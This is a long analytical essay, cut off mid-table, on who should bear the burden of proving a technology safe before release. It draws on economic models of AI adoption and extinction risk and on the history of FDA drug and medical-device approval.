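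Suppose someone monitors the tool after release and switches it off at the first sign of trouble, which reduces the harm to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, whether or not the tool was tested first. Releasing now is worth 90 − 0.02H and testing first is worth 72.9 − 0.004H, so testing is better only when H exceeds about 1,069. The tool with a possible harm of 500, which was worth testing first without monitoring, can now be released immediately. This is a good argument for a permissive presumption in places that keep records and can stop using a tool quickly. But it assumes that monitoring is free and always works, so a regulator who relies on monitoring should probably make it a condition of permission.

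### Keeping the choice open

In the example, all the evidence arrives before release. Often some evidence arrives after release, and then it matters whether anyone can still act on it.

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the development of wild land, which nobody can fully restore afterwards. They showed that if people expect to learn more, an irreversible project has to do better than break even on average to be worth starting now. This is true even for someone who isn't averse to risk. People can use new information only if they still have a choice, and waiting preserves that choice. Economists call the value of keeping it "option value".

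Suppose a tool will be available for two years. It brings a net benefit of 50 a year if it is safe and a net harm of 300 a year if it is not, and the chance that it is unsafe is again 10%. One year's use is worth 45 − 30 = 15 on average, so a simple calculation favours release. But suppose researchers will know by the end of the first year whether the tool is safe, even if nobody has used it.

If users can stop using the tool, releasing it now is worth 15 in the first year and 45 in the second, because they will drop it if it turns out to be unsafe. The total is 60, compared with 45 for waiting. If users cannot stop, releasing now is worth only 15 in each year, or 30 in total, and waiting is still worth 45. Waiting is therefore better when adoption is irreversible, even though the tool's expected value in its first year is the same in both cases.

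Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting, and it can continue after the reasons for it are gone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) warns that a brief moratorium on AI could become a permanent ban. The people who influence the decision will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so each new group may find its own reasons to wait a little longer.

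Comparing how much room each option leaves for changing course is more useful than just pointing out that one of them is irreversible. Waiting a year normally means losing a year's benefit but leaves the decision open, while publishing a model for anyone to download leaves almost nothing to decide. But a refusal that nobody will ever reconsider is just as final. Setting a date to review it would help keep the decision open.

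### When use itself produces the evidence

The two-year example assumed that researchers would learn the truth without anyone using the tool. The economist Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where harm is discovered only through use. When learning requires use, people learn nothing during a year of waiting, and waiting is worth only the 15 gained from the year of use that follows.

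| | Researchers find out without use | Only use reveals the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Users can stop | Release now 60, wait 45 | Release now 60, wait 15 |
| Users cannot stop | Release now 30, wait 45 | Release now 30, wait 15 |

Waiting is better in only one of the four cases, where researchers can learn without use and users cannot stop.

Gans also allows partial adoption in his model and assumes that wider use makes people more likely to notice a harm. If use is irreversible and only use reveals the danger, the best plan for this tool is to start with about 75% of possible users, which is worth about 32. People who are optimistic about a tool should therefore hold back a little.

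Pessimists may have reason to try a tool before it is proven safe. Suppose the chance of danger is 20%, and the first year of use loses 20 on average. If users can stop, the second year gains 40 on average, because by then they know whether to continue. Trying the tool is therefore worth 20 overall, while refusing it is worth nothing. A presumption against every tool with a negative expected value would rule out this kind of experiment.

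Whether we learn more from laboratory tests or from real use depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when they resemble actual use, as they often do for drugs and building materials. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, generative AI may make it harder for schools to assess pupils, but it may also give pupils new ways to learn. A trial in a few classrooms won't show how the whole school system would adapt. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, also lists misinformation and the replacement of workers as harms of this kind.

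However, people learn little from using a product unless somebody keeps records, as with the hospital's ranking tool. Some harms also take time to appear no matter how many people use the product. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes this in its model, where people learn partly by scaling up a technology and partly by letting time pass.

The case for learning by use is weakest for catastrophes, which leave little chance to correct the mistake. If a model could help somebody start a pandemic, even a year without one would be weak evidence that the model was safe. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans argues for learning through small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, rather than through unlimited release.

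### Who can find out most cheaply?

The cost of producing evidence of safety depends on who has to produce it. A developer has the model, the data and the engineers who built the model. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the firm always knows at least as much as the regulator, which seems realistic for most AI products.

Suppose outsiders without this access could run the same test on the tool with a benefit of 100, but would need four years and use up 40 of that benefit. Testing would then be the best choice only for harms between about 518 and 2,430, instead of between 214 and 3,645. Rules often put the burden on whoever can produce the evidence most easily, partly because testing is then worthwhile for more products.

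The default also affects whether anyone looks for the evidence. When a developer can release a tool without showing that it is safe, it has little reason to test a tool it suspects is dangerous, apart from the risk of paying damages later. Requiring proof before release forces the developer to test the tool or give up the market.

The party that can most easily produce evidence of safety may also have the strongest motive to slant it. A rule can address this by making the developer open its system to an outside tester and pay for the test. The party with the easiest access to evidence can also change. Once a hospital is using an AI tool, it holds the patients' records, which the developer may never see. It would then make sense to put the burden of proof on the developer before the sale and on the hospital afterwards.

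### How slowly should an economy adopt AI?

Economists have applied these ideas to AI as a whole, with very different results. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some of the sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. For example, secondary schools might come to rely on chatbots and be unable to drop them after they proved to harm learning. The more capable the technology is by then, the more damage it does.

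People learn about the danger of AI just by waiting, because each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely to come. A sector should adopt AI when the gain from a year of using it exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. That loss is the chance of a disaster in that year, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the harm if it can't. The sectors that would suffer least should therefore adopt first, and adoption should start slowly and speed up later.

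Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors that have adopted the technology then cannot stop using it. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

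In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is large, for two reasons. Faster growth makes the possible damage grow faster too. It also means that most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of it. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth leads to faster adoption.

The slow pace also depends a lot on a less obvious assumption, that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. Under the paper's formula, no sector should switch for about the first 18 years in the slower-growth case, or the first 9 in the faster one, partly because switching brings so little gain at first. The model would not fit a hospital tool that already outperforms the nurses.

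In the model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes, or a rule that bans the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and permits it in the others. They call this rule a regulatory sandbox, although it is not a supervised trial of the kind Kaivanto defends.

Gans disagrees with them mainly about how people learn. In their model, people learn nothing from using a technology that they would not learn by waiting, so there is no reason to adopt it early to learn more. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn or might add to the danger, and leave both possibilities for later work.

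### Growth, longer lives and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, leaves out learning and considers how much risk of human extinction economic growth could justify. In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The extinction risk from one more year of AI therefore costs about 6% of consumption, less than the 10% gain. If the risk were 2%, the cost would be 12%, and society should stop at once.

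Even if the annual risk of extinction is 1%, society should eventually stop using the AI. As people grow richer, more consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. When to stop depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the value falls faster, at a rate economists call a risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

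Bostrom reaches much more permissive conclusions about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and he compares them to a patient deciding whether to have risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 of them die every day. If people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence but 1,400 years if they survive its launch, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

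After comparing building superintelligence now with never building it, Bostrom allows for waiting while research makes AI safer. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year's research removes more risk than people face from ordinary causes of death in that year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of initial risk and rate of safety progress. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes about two percentage points of risk. People face about the same risk from ordinary causes of death in that year, so the best delay is only about eight months. If the chance starts at 50%, the best delay is more than nine years.

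A more detailed version assumes that safety research goes fastest just after a capable system exists, since researchers can then study the system itself. Bostrom advises developing the capability quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. He also adds safety tests, and finds that it is better to plan to act on their results than to fix a launch date in advance. In one scenario testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years, and in another it shortens it from 6.3 to 4.2. But he points out that tests are of little use unless the people in charge will let the results change their decision. Even this fairly permissive argument supports a presumption against immediate deployment in many cases.

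### Which assumptions make the difference?

Changing one assumption within a model can move its answer a long way.

| Model | Change in the assumption | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, one-off extinction risk | Extra consumption loses its value faster (risk aversion of 2 instead of about 1) | Accept a risk of up to 35% | Up to 4.9% |
| Jones, risk aversion of 2 | AI also halves the death rate | Up to 4.9% | Up to 29% |
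| Jones, risk aversion of 2 | AI brings infinite consumption instead of 10% growth, but no longer lives | Up to 4.9% | Up to 7.1% |
| Bostrom, now or never | Success adds 20 years of life instead of 1,360 | Up to 97% | Up to 33% |
| Bostrom, 20% risk falling by a tenth a year | People discount future years by 3% annually | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will make people live longer. In Jones's model, even unlimited wealth justifies little more risk than fast growth does, because the benefit a rich person can get from more consumption is limited. Longer lives justify more risk because they directly offset the risk of death. If AI only makes people richer, Jones's figures support caution about extinction. Someone who expects AI to cure ageing will find Bostrom's argument stronger, although a cure is at least as speculative as extinction.

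The acceptable risk also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom leaves out future generations but says that any overall judgment would need to include them. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept higher risks. The 97% figure is a limit of the selfish kind. In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk, which can exceed 90%, because all later generations live longer too.

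Delays are long in Acemoglu and Lensman's model and short in Bostrom's also partly because waiting does different kinds of harm. People lose some output in the first model, while in the second many die before they can receive benefits such as an end to ageing. Neither result is much help to a hospital deciding about a ranking tool, which it can switch off and which offers no benefit on that scale. For decisions like that, Gans's distinction between learning in a laboratory and learning by use is probably the most helpful part of this literature.

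### The objection that nobody knows the probabilities

All of these calculations need a probability of harm, and critics can fairly object that nobody has one. Jones himself describes his annual risk figures as "completely made up". Acemoglu and Lensman concede that the values in their model are hugely uncertain. Coding errors can also change the results. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's model to include pauses, and in 2025 reported an error in the code. In the corrected version, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

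The usual reply is that people who refuse to estimate the odds still act as if they had. In the first example, where the possible harm is 1,000, releasing the tool untested makes sense only if the chance of danger is below about 2.3%. Refusing it even after it passes the test makes sense only if that chance was above about 29% before the test. Anyone whose estimate lies between those figures should test, so people can agree on testing without agreeing on a number.

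This reply works well for ordinary products, but less well for catastrophes. If the possible harm were 1,000,000, the same test would be the right choice only for chances between about 1 in 42,000 and 1 in 2,500. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event that precisely. But anyone who thinks the chance of harm is greater than 1 in 2,500 can still conclude from the calculation that the developer needs a much better test before it can justify release.

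Another approach is to look for rules that work without exact probabilities. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a speed limit that caps how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period, based on the evidence so far. They prove that no other rule has a better worst case, whatever the firm may learn privately. They reason that a firm with more to gain and less to lose than society will hold back only when it has a good reason, so the regulator can safely let it go slower than the limit. The regulator still needs an initial estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful, because the speed limit only protects against not knowing what the firm knows.

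Under some proposals for frontier AI, a developer promises both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to limit the delay, so that a rival does not catch up. Whether the developer can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Gan (2026) argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a regulator does not need to know the exact rate, only that it meets a minimum.

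In his main scenario, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling without new safety work. If the developer put all its computing power into safety research, bringing the risk down to the ceiling would take about 17 months at the rate he treats as standard. The deadline allows 30 months. The developer therefore can't keep both promises unless research is at least 57% as productive as the standard rate, and in practice research must be somewhat more productive than that because the developer also has to build the model. A plan that does safety research before development could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%.

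This only partly answers the objection. The other figures in the scenario come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A regulator would still need evidence for the minimum, and Gan acknowledges that nobody has yet measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

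## What has drug approval shown about putting the burden on the maker?

Drug regulation offers much more evidence than AI does. Regulators have been approving, delaying and refusing drugs for almost ninety years, and researchers have measured many of the results. The United States is a useful case because it has tried two presumptions. From 1938, a company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected in time. Since 1962, companies have needed the FDA's approval first.

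### How thalidomide stayed off the American market

Congress passed the 1938 law after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. A company now had to file an application with evidence that its drug was safe, and it could start selling after 60 days if the FDA had not rejected the application. The EU's 30-day rule for real-world tests of AI uses the same kind of tacit approval. The FDA could not demand evidence that the drug worked, but Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* quotes a commissioner who said that the agency did consider effectiveness when judging the safety of lifesaving drugs.

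In September 1960, the American firm Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The agency gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the month before. Kelsey recalls in *Autobiographical Reflections* that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy case for a newcomer.

Kelsey could stop the 60-day clock by declaring the application incomplete, as long as she specified what was missing. The company then had to resubmit, which gave the agency another 60 days. Staff got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day, because a drug could go on sale if everyone forgot about its application. As Kelsey understood it, this had happened once.

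All three reviewers of thalidomide found gaps in the application. The chemist caught errors in the translations from German, and the pharmacologist questioned how well the body absorbed the drug. Kelsey thought that many of the roughly thirty doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. Early in 1961, she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful and possibly permanent nerve damage in patients taking the drug. She reasoned that if it could do this to an adult within months, it might also harm a fetus. Merrell offered to put a warning on the label but would not study the drug's effects in pregnancy. About a year after she first refused the application, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of babies.

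Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* states that Kelsey had to prove the drug unsafe to refuse it. By her own account, she only had to identify the missing evidence. The difference was decisive, because she had no evidence of danger when the application arrived. Merrell had the burden of producing evidence, even though its application would have succeeded by default if the FDA had not responded. Approval would have made the drug much harder to stop. Kelsey remembered withdrawal as "quite a tedious procedure", which was one reason to settle every doubt beforehand.

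But the presumption only blocked sales of the drug. Companies could hand out unapproved drugs for "investigational" use with almost no supervision, and nobody had to tell patients that a drug was experimental. Seidman reports that doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets and gave the drug to about 20,000 people. Ten babies with birth defects were born to women who had taken these tablets early in pregnancy. *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports that the FDA counted 17 American cases. That figure is probably higher because it includes women who got the drug abroad.

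### What the 1962 law added

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required a company to get the FDA's express approval before selling a drug. Previously, the company could sell it if the FDA didn't object. The company now also had to submit its plans to the agency before testing the drug on people, and provide "substantial evidence" that the drug worked, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations".

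The new effectiveness standard would not have stopped thalidomide, because the drug did help people sleep. The standard addressed concerns from hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver had already been holding on drug prices and exaggerated advertising. The thalidomide scandal gave Congress a reason to act on them.

The standard of proof rose along with the burden. Seidman reports that Parke-Davis submitted applications of 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962, and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968.

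Congress also told the FDA to review the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Panels of outside experts did most of the evaluation in the late 1960s, and the FDA then spent many years acting on their reports and arguing with manufacturers. By 1984, it had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still undecided.

About three in ten products had therefore been on sale without adequate evidence that they worked. Some of the 1,051 may have been effective but failed because nobody had run a good enough trial, and under the new law the maker bore the consequences. But the makers had years to run one, and a company with an effective drug had a strong reason to do it.

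### Did the law keep good drugs away?

Far fewer new drugs appeared in the United States after 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, count "new chemical entities", compounds nobody had marketed before. Companies introduced 233 of them from 1957 to 1961, 93 from 1962 to 1966, and 76 from 1967 to 1971.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to estimate the losses from the 1962 amendments, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He estimated how the number of new drugs had responded to demand between 1948 and 1962, then used that pattern to predict how many would have appeared without the amendments. Fewer appeared than he predicted, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

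Peltzman also tried to measure how much money patients had been wasting on drugs that didn't work. He reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors, demand for a new drug should fall as they learned how well it worked. He compared demand soon after a drug's launch with demand four years later and found little difference. He concluded that the law saved patients about $100 million a year in wasted spending, but that they lost $300–400 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because weaker competition kept prices up.

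Both steps are open to serious objections. Grabowski and his co-authors point out that Peltzman's prediction left out other changes around 1962. Researchers may have used up the easiest discoveries, and better methods for detecting toxicity made testing more expensive. Thalidomide also frightened doctors and companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a congressional committee that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

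The estimate of wasted money assumes that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works. Seidman doubts this, because a doctor who treats patients one at a time has no control group. If doctors can't tell, steady demand is no evidence that a drug is any good. The FDA's review of older drugs supports this objection, since doctors had gone on prescribing many products that could not pass it. (The two sets of evidence do not cover quite the same drugs. Peltzman looked at new chemical entities, and expert ratings put fewer than 10% of those in the ineffective class both before and after 1962. The FDA's review also covered new combinations and versions of old ingredients.)

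Grabowski and colleagues found little support for the argument, made by some FDA officials, that only unimportant drugs had disappeared. New chemical entities made up 20% of drug sales in the five years to 1961 but only 5.5% in the five years to 1971, which is hard to explain if the best new drugs were still arriving at the old rate.

For a better comparison, they used Britain, where companies faced the same science and the same shock from thalidomide but did not need formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. The number of new drugs each country's industry discovered for a given amount of research spending fell in both countries, so the American law could not explain the whole decline. But the drop was larger in the United States, and they concluded that regulation had roughly doubled the cost of each new American drug. Their estimate is more persuasive than Peltzman's. It is probably too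 low, because they treated the entire British decline as unrelated to regulation.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, studied delays in the arrival of new drugs in the United States by comparing it with Britain. Of the new drugs that reached both countries between 1962 and 1971, 43 appeared first in Britain, 14 appeared first in the United States, and 25 arrived in the same year. Another 77 were available only in Britain, compared with 21 only in the United States. People called the American delay the "drug lag".

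A count of missing drugs doesn't measure how many of them patients needed. In 1960, the count would have included thalidomide. Later it would have included practolol, a heart drug that doctors could prescribe in Britain but not in the United States. Practolol damaged some patients' eyes so badly that they lost their sight, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Wardell did find some drugs in Britain that would clearly have helped Americans, so the lag did real harm.

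The harm from delay is clearest when a disease is spreading and a product is very effective. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent economic study, finds that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". The companies still had to run trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, so the finding supports fast review more than it supports abandoning the burden of proof.

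### Drugs that turned out worse than expected

Even the stricter rule lets through drugs whose dangers appear later. In a 2017 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of almost 12 years. About a third, 71 of them, had at least one new safety problem serious enough for the FDA to issue a safety communication or add its strongest warning, or for the product to leave the market. The first problem typically emerged about four years after approval.

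Few of these were false approvals. Only three products were withdrawn for safety reasons, and a cancer drug with a new heart warning may still be worth taking. But the study does show how much a trial can miss. A drug that injures one patient in 10,000 will often injure no one in a trial of 3,000.

A drug can also turn out not to help. Since 1992, the FDA has offered accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases. As BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains, a company can get approval by showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that should predict a benefit to patients. In cancer, this is often tumour shrinkage. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit. In effect, the drug gets a rebuttable presumption in its favour, and its maker has to test that presumption.

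Ian Liu and colleagues examined accelerated approval of cancer drugs in a 2024 article in *JAMA*. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit, meaning longer survival or better quality of life, for 20 of the 46 uses approved this way between 2013 and 2017. Ten of the 46 had been withdrawn. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, at least nine of them without such evidence.

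Withdrawal can be slow even when the confirmatory trial fails. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, and FDA staff proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the company contested the proposal and the drug kept its approval until 2023. Kelsey's worry that approvals are hard to take back was still justified sixty years later. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which at least stops companies from delaying the start.

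Many cancer drugs never undergo this second test. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes another *JAMA* study, which found that most approvals for adult cancers over two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints. Regular approval does not automatically require a confirmatory trial, so the formally stricter route can produce less evidence.

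### What review deadlines did

By the early 1990s, companies and patients were complaining about slow reviews. Under a 1992 law, companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency commits to deadlines. It now aims to review most standard applications for new drugs in about ten months and urgent ones in about six, after an initial filing period. If it misses a deadline, the drug is no longer approved automatically, as it was before 1962, and the agency only has to explain the delay to Congress and the companies.

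In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and co-authors used sales figures to estimate that earlier access to drugs was worth $14–31 billion to patients and companies. At $100,000 per life-year, that equals 140,000–310,000 life-years. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, they put the harm from drugs of the same period that were later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 life-years.

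These life-years were calculated from dollar amounts rather than by counting patients who lived longer. The estimate assumes that sales reflect what a drug is worth, and the same assumption is the weak point in Peltzman's work. Still, the gain far exceeds the estimated harm, and the extra reviewers could speed up decisions without any change in the standard of proof.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found a different problem in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). After the deadlines took effect, approvals clustered in the last weeks before them. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a later severe warning. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to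 27.8.

FDA staff disputed the data, but Downing and colleagues found a similar pattern in their later set of drugs, where products approved close to a deadline had safety problems at 1.9 times the rate of the others. Products reviewed in less than 200 days had about half the rate of the rest. Some of this is probably because easy cases finish early and difficult ones take longer. The pattern also suggests that speed is less dangerous than having to decide by a deadline.

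The two studies are compatible. Deadlines and fees probably helped patients on the whole, but also led the FDA to approve some drugs it should have examined longer. An agency could keep much of the benefit of deadlines while allowing a short extension when reviewers name a specific unanswered question, much as Kelsey did.

### How strong should the proof be?

For most of the period since 1962, the FDA has normally expected two successful trials. The statistical threshold for each trial is set so that a drug with no effect would pass by luck 2.5% of the time. We can't work out from this threshold alone how many approved drugs are useless, because that also depends on how many useless drugs companies test.

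Suppose each trial is large enough to detect 90% of effective drugs at the usual threshold. The table compares the two-trial rule with a single trial at that threshold and a single trial of the same size at a threshold ten times as loose.

| Rule | Effective drugs refused | Useless drugs among those approved, if 1 in 10 candidates works | The same, if half of candidates work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, 2.5% threshold | 19% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
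| One trial, 2.5% threshold | 10% | 20% | 2.7% |
| One trial, 25% threshold | 0.5% | 69% | 20% |

Requiring a second trial is very valuable when most candidate drugs are useless, but much less so when half of them work. It also nearly doubles the share of effective drugs that the regulator refuses.

Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated the best approval threshold for different diseases in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). Approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects without any benefit, while rejecting an effective one leaves them with the disease. The researchers used national data on death and disability to estimate each disease's severity, then looked for the trial size and threshold that would minimise the total expected harm. Their Bayesian method starts from a probability that the drug works and updates it with the trial's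 results.

The best threshold was between about 24% and 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which people often live with for many years. On these figures, applying the usual 2.5% standard of proof to both diseases is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer.

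The argument for varying the standard is strong, but adopting the 25% figure directly would be a serious mistake because companies would change their behavior in response.

A company with a substance that does nothing could still run a $30 million trial and hope for a lucky result. At a 2.5% threshold, that gamble pays only if approval is worth more than $1.2 billion. If the company needs two lucky results at that threshold, and gives up after a first failure, approval has to be worth about $49 billion. At a 25% threshold with one trial, it only has to be worth more than $120 million. A looser threshold would therefore attract more useless candidates, which would move the FDA from the right-hand column of the table towards the middle one.

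### From two trials to one

Since 1997, Congress has allowed the FDA to accept one good trial with "confirmatory evidence", such as laboratory findings or results from similar drugs. In February 2026, two of the agency's leaders announced that this would become the default. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) argue that scientists now understand much better how drugs work, so companies seldom test substances with no real promise. They estimate that a final-stage trial costs $30–150 million.

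Prasad and Makary are claiming that modern drugs belong in the right-hand column of the table. That is plausible for a drug that corrects a known genetic fault, but much less so for one that treats a disease whose cause nobody understands. They accept that the FDA may still require a second trial when a drug's mechanism is vague or the first trial measured only a surrogate endpoint.

FDA's draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (June 2026), is more careful than the announcement. It generally expects a company with one trial to have either strong confirmatory evidence, usually from related trials, or a "highly persuasive" result. It warns that the 2.5% threshold may be too loose for a single trial if the drug seemed unlikely to work beforehand, but it also allows a looser threshold in some circumstances. This is close to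 the Bayesian reasoning of Isakov and her co-authors, although the FDA does not set a threshold for each disease.

The law has not changed, and the company still has to prove that its drug works. But the law firm Arnold & Porter suggests in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas companies used to have to justify leaving it out.

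Practice had changed well before the announcement. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined every new drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. Prasad and Makary reply that an official default still matters because people and institutions anchor on it. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials were uneasy about how the agency developed and announced the policy. It is too early to know whether the change has let through more useless drugs.

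The FDA has gone further for treatments that doctors design for very small groups of patients, sometimes for a single person. Its leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism" route in 2025, and draft guidance followed in February 2026. Under this route, a company could seek approval based on a well-understood genetic cause, evidence that the treatment had reached its target, and improvement in the patients. A randomised trial is often impossible in these cases, so strictly requiring one would amount to banning the treatment.

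### Does approval create knowledge?

Supporters of approval also argue that it leads companies to learn how their drugs work, a benefit that does not depend on how many bad drugs the FDA stops. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who holds that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

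In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) defines approval regulation as required experiments combined with a regulator's veto, and doubts that a simple version would suit frontier AI. He argues that drug companies run more experiments under approval regulation because the regulator wants more certainty than the companies would need to launch a drug. They also have reason to behave well, because they will return to the regulator with other drugs.

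There is decent evidence for this. Before 1962, the FDA often had little evidence beyond testimonials, and a later review found that the makers of about a thousand products could not show that the drugs worked. Seidman adds that in the 1970s, manufacturers made broader claims for their drugs and disclosed less about the hazards in Latin America, where markets were less regulated, than in the United States.

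However, some of the improvement would have happened anyway, because toxicology was advancing and companies had their own reasons to avoid another thalidomide. A high standard can also keep anyone from learning whether a drug works, since a company that can't afford the trials will drop it. This is a real loss, because each new drug cost more to develop after 1962.

The public may also have to wait for trial results. Kaplan reports that companies and other sponsors took longer on average to post their results than the one year the law allows. AI Now Institute notes that the FDA has much less power once a drug is on sale, which fits the slow withdrawal of Makena. A regulator that wants evidence about long-term effects therefore has to make the company commit to providing it, with a deadline and a penalty for missing it, before letting the company sell.

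## What do medical devices show about lighter approval?

Nearly every new drug needs the FDA's approval, but most new medical devices reach American patients by an easier route. A 1976 law extended the agency's oversight to devices, from tongue depressors to pacemakers. How much a manufacturer must prove depends on how dangerous the device could be and whether a similar device is already on sale. Devices therefore offer some evidence of what happens when a regulator requires less proof. Many medical AI systems count as devices, so the same rules apply to them.

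### Four routes to the market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, from Class I (lowest) to Class III (highest). Makers of Class I devices generally only have to register their facilities, as Rogers (2025) explains in *Regulating the Innovators*. The devices are exempt from review, so makers can sell them unless the agency steps in.

Most Class II devices need 510(k) clearance. To get it, the maker picks a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. According to FDA wording in *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The maker bears the burden of justification, as a drug company does, but it only has to prove similarity,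 not that patients do better with the device than without it.

A new kind of device may have no predicate, even if its risk is modest. Since 1997, the De Novo route has let such a device avoid Class III. Its maker has to show that the general rules for devices, plus any special requirements for that type, provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category, and makers of later devices can use the device as a predicate.

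Class III devices generally need premarket approval. The maker must provide reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective, which usually takes a clinical trial. Few devices take this route. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) covers 28,556 devices that the FDA cleared or approved between 2008 and 2017, of which only 310 had premarket approval.

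| Route | What the maker must show before sale | Usual evidence | Median review time for AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Nothing about the particular device | None | No review |
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | Technical comparison and laboratory tests, often without a trial | 134 days |
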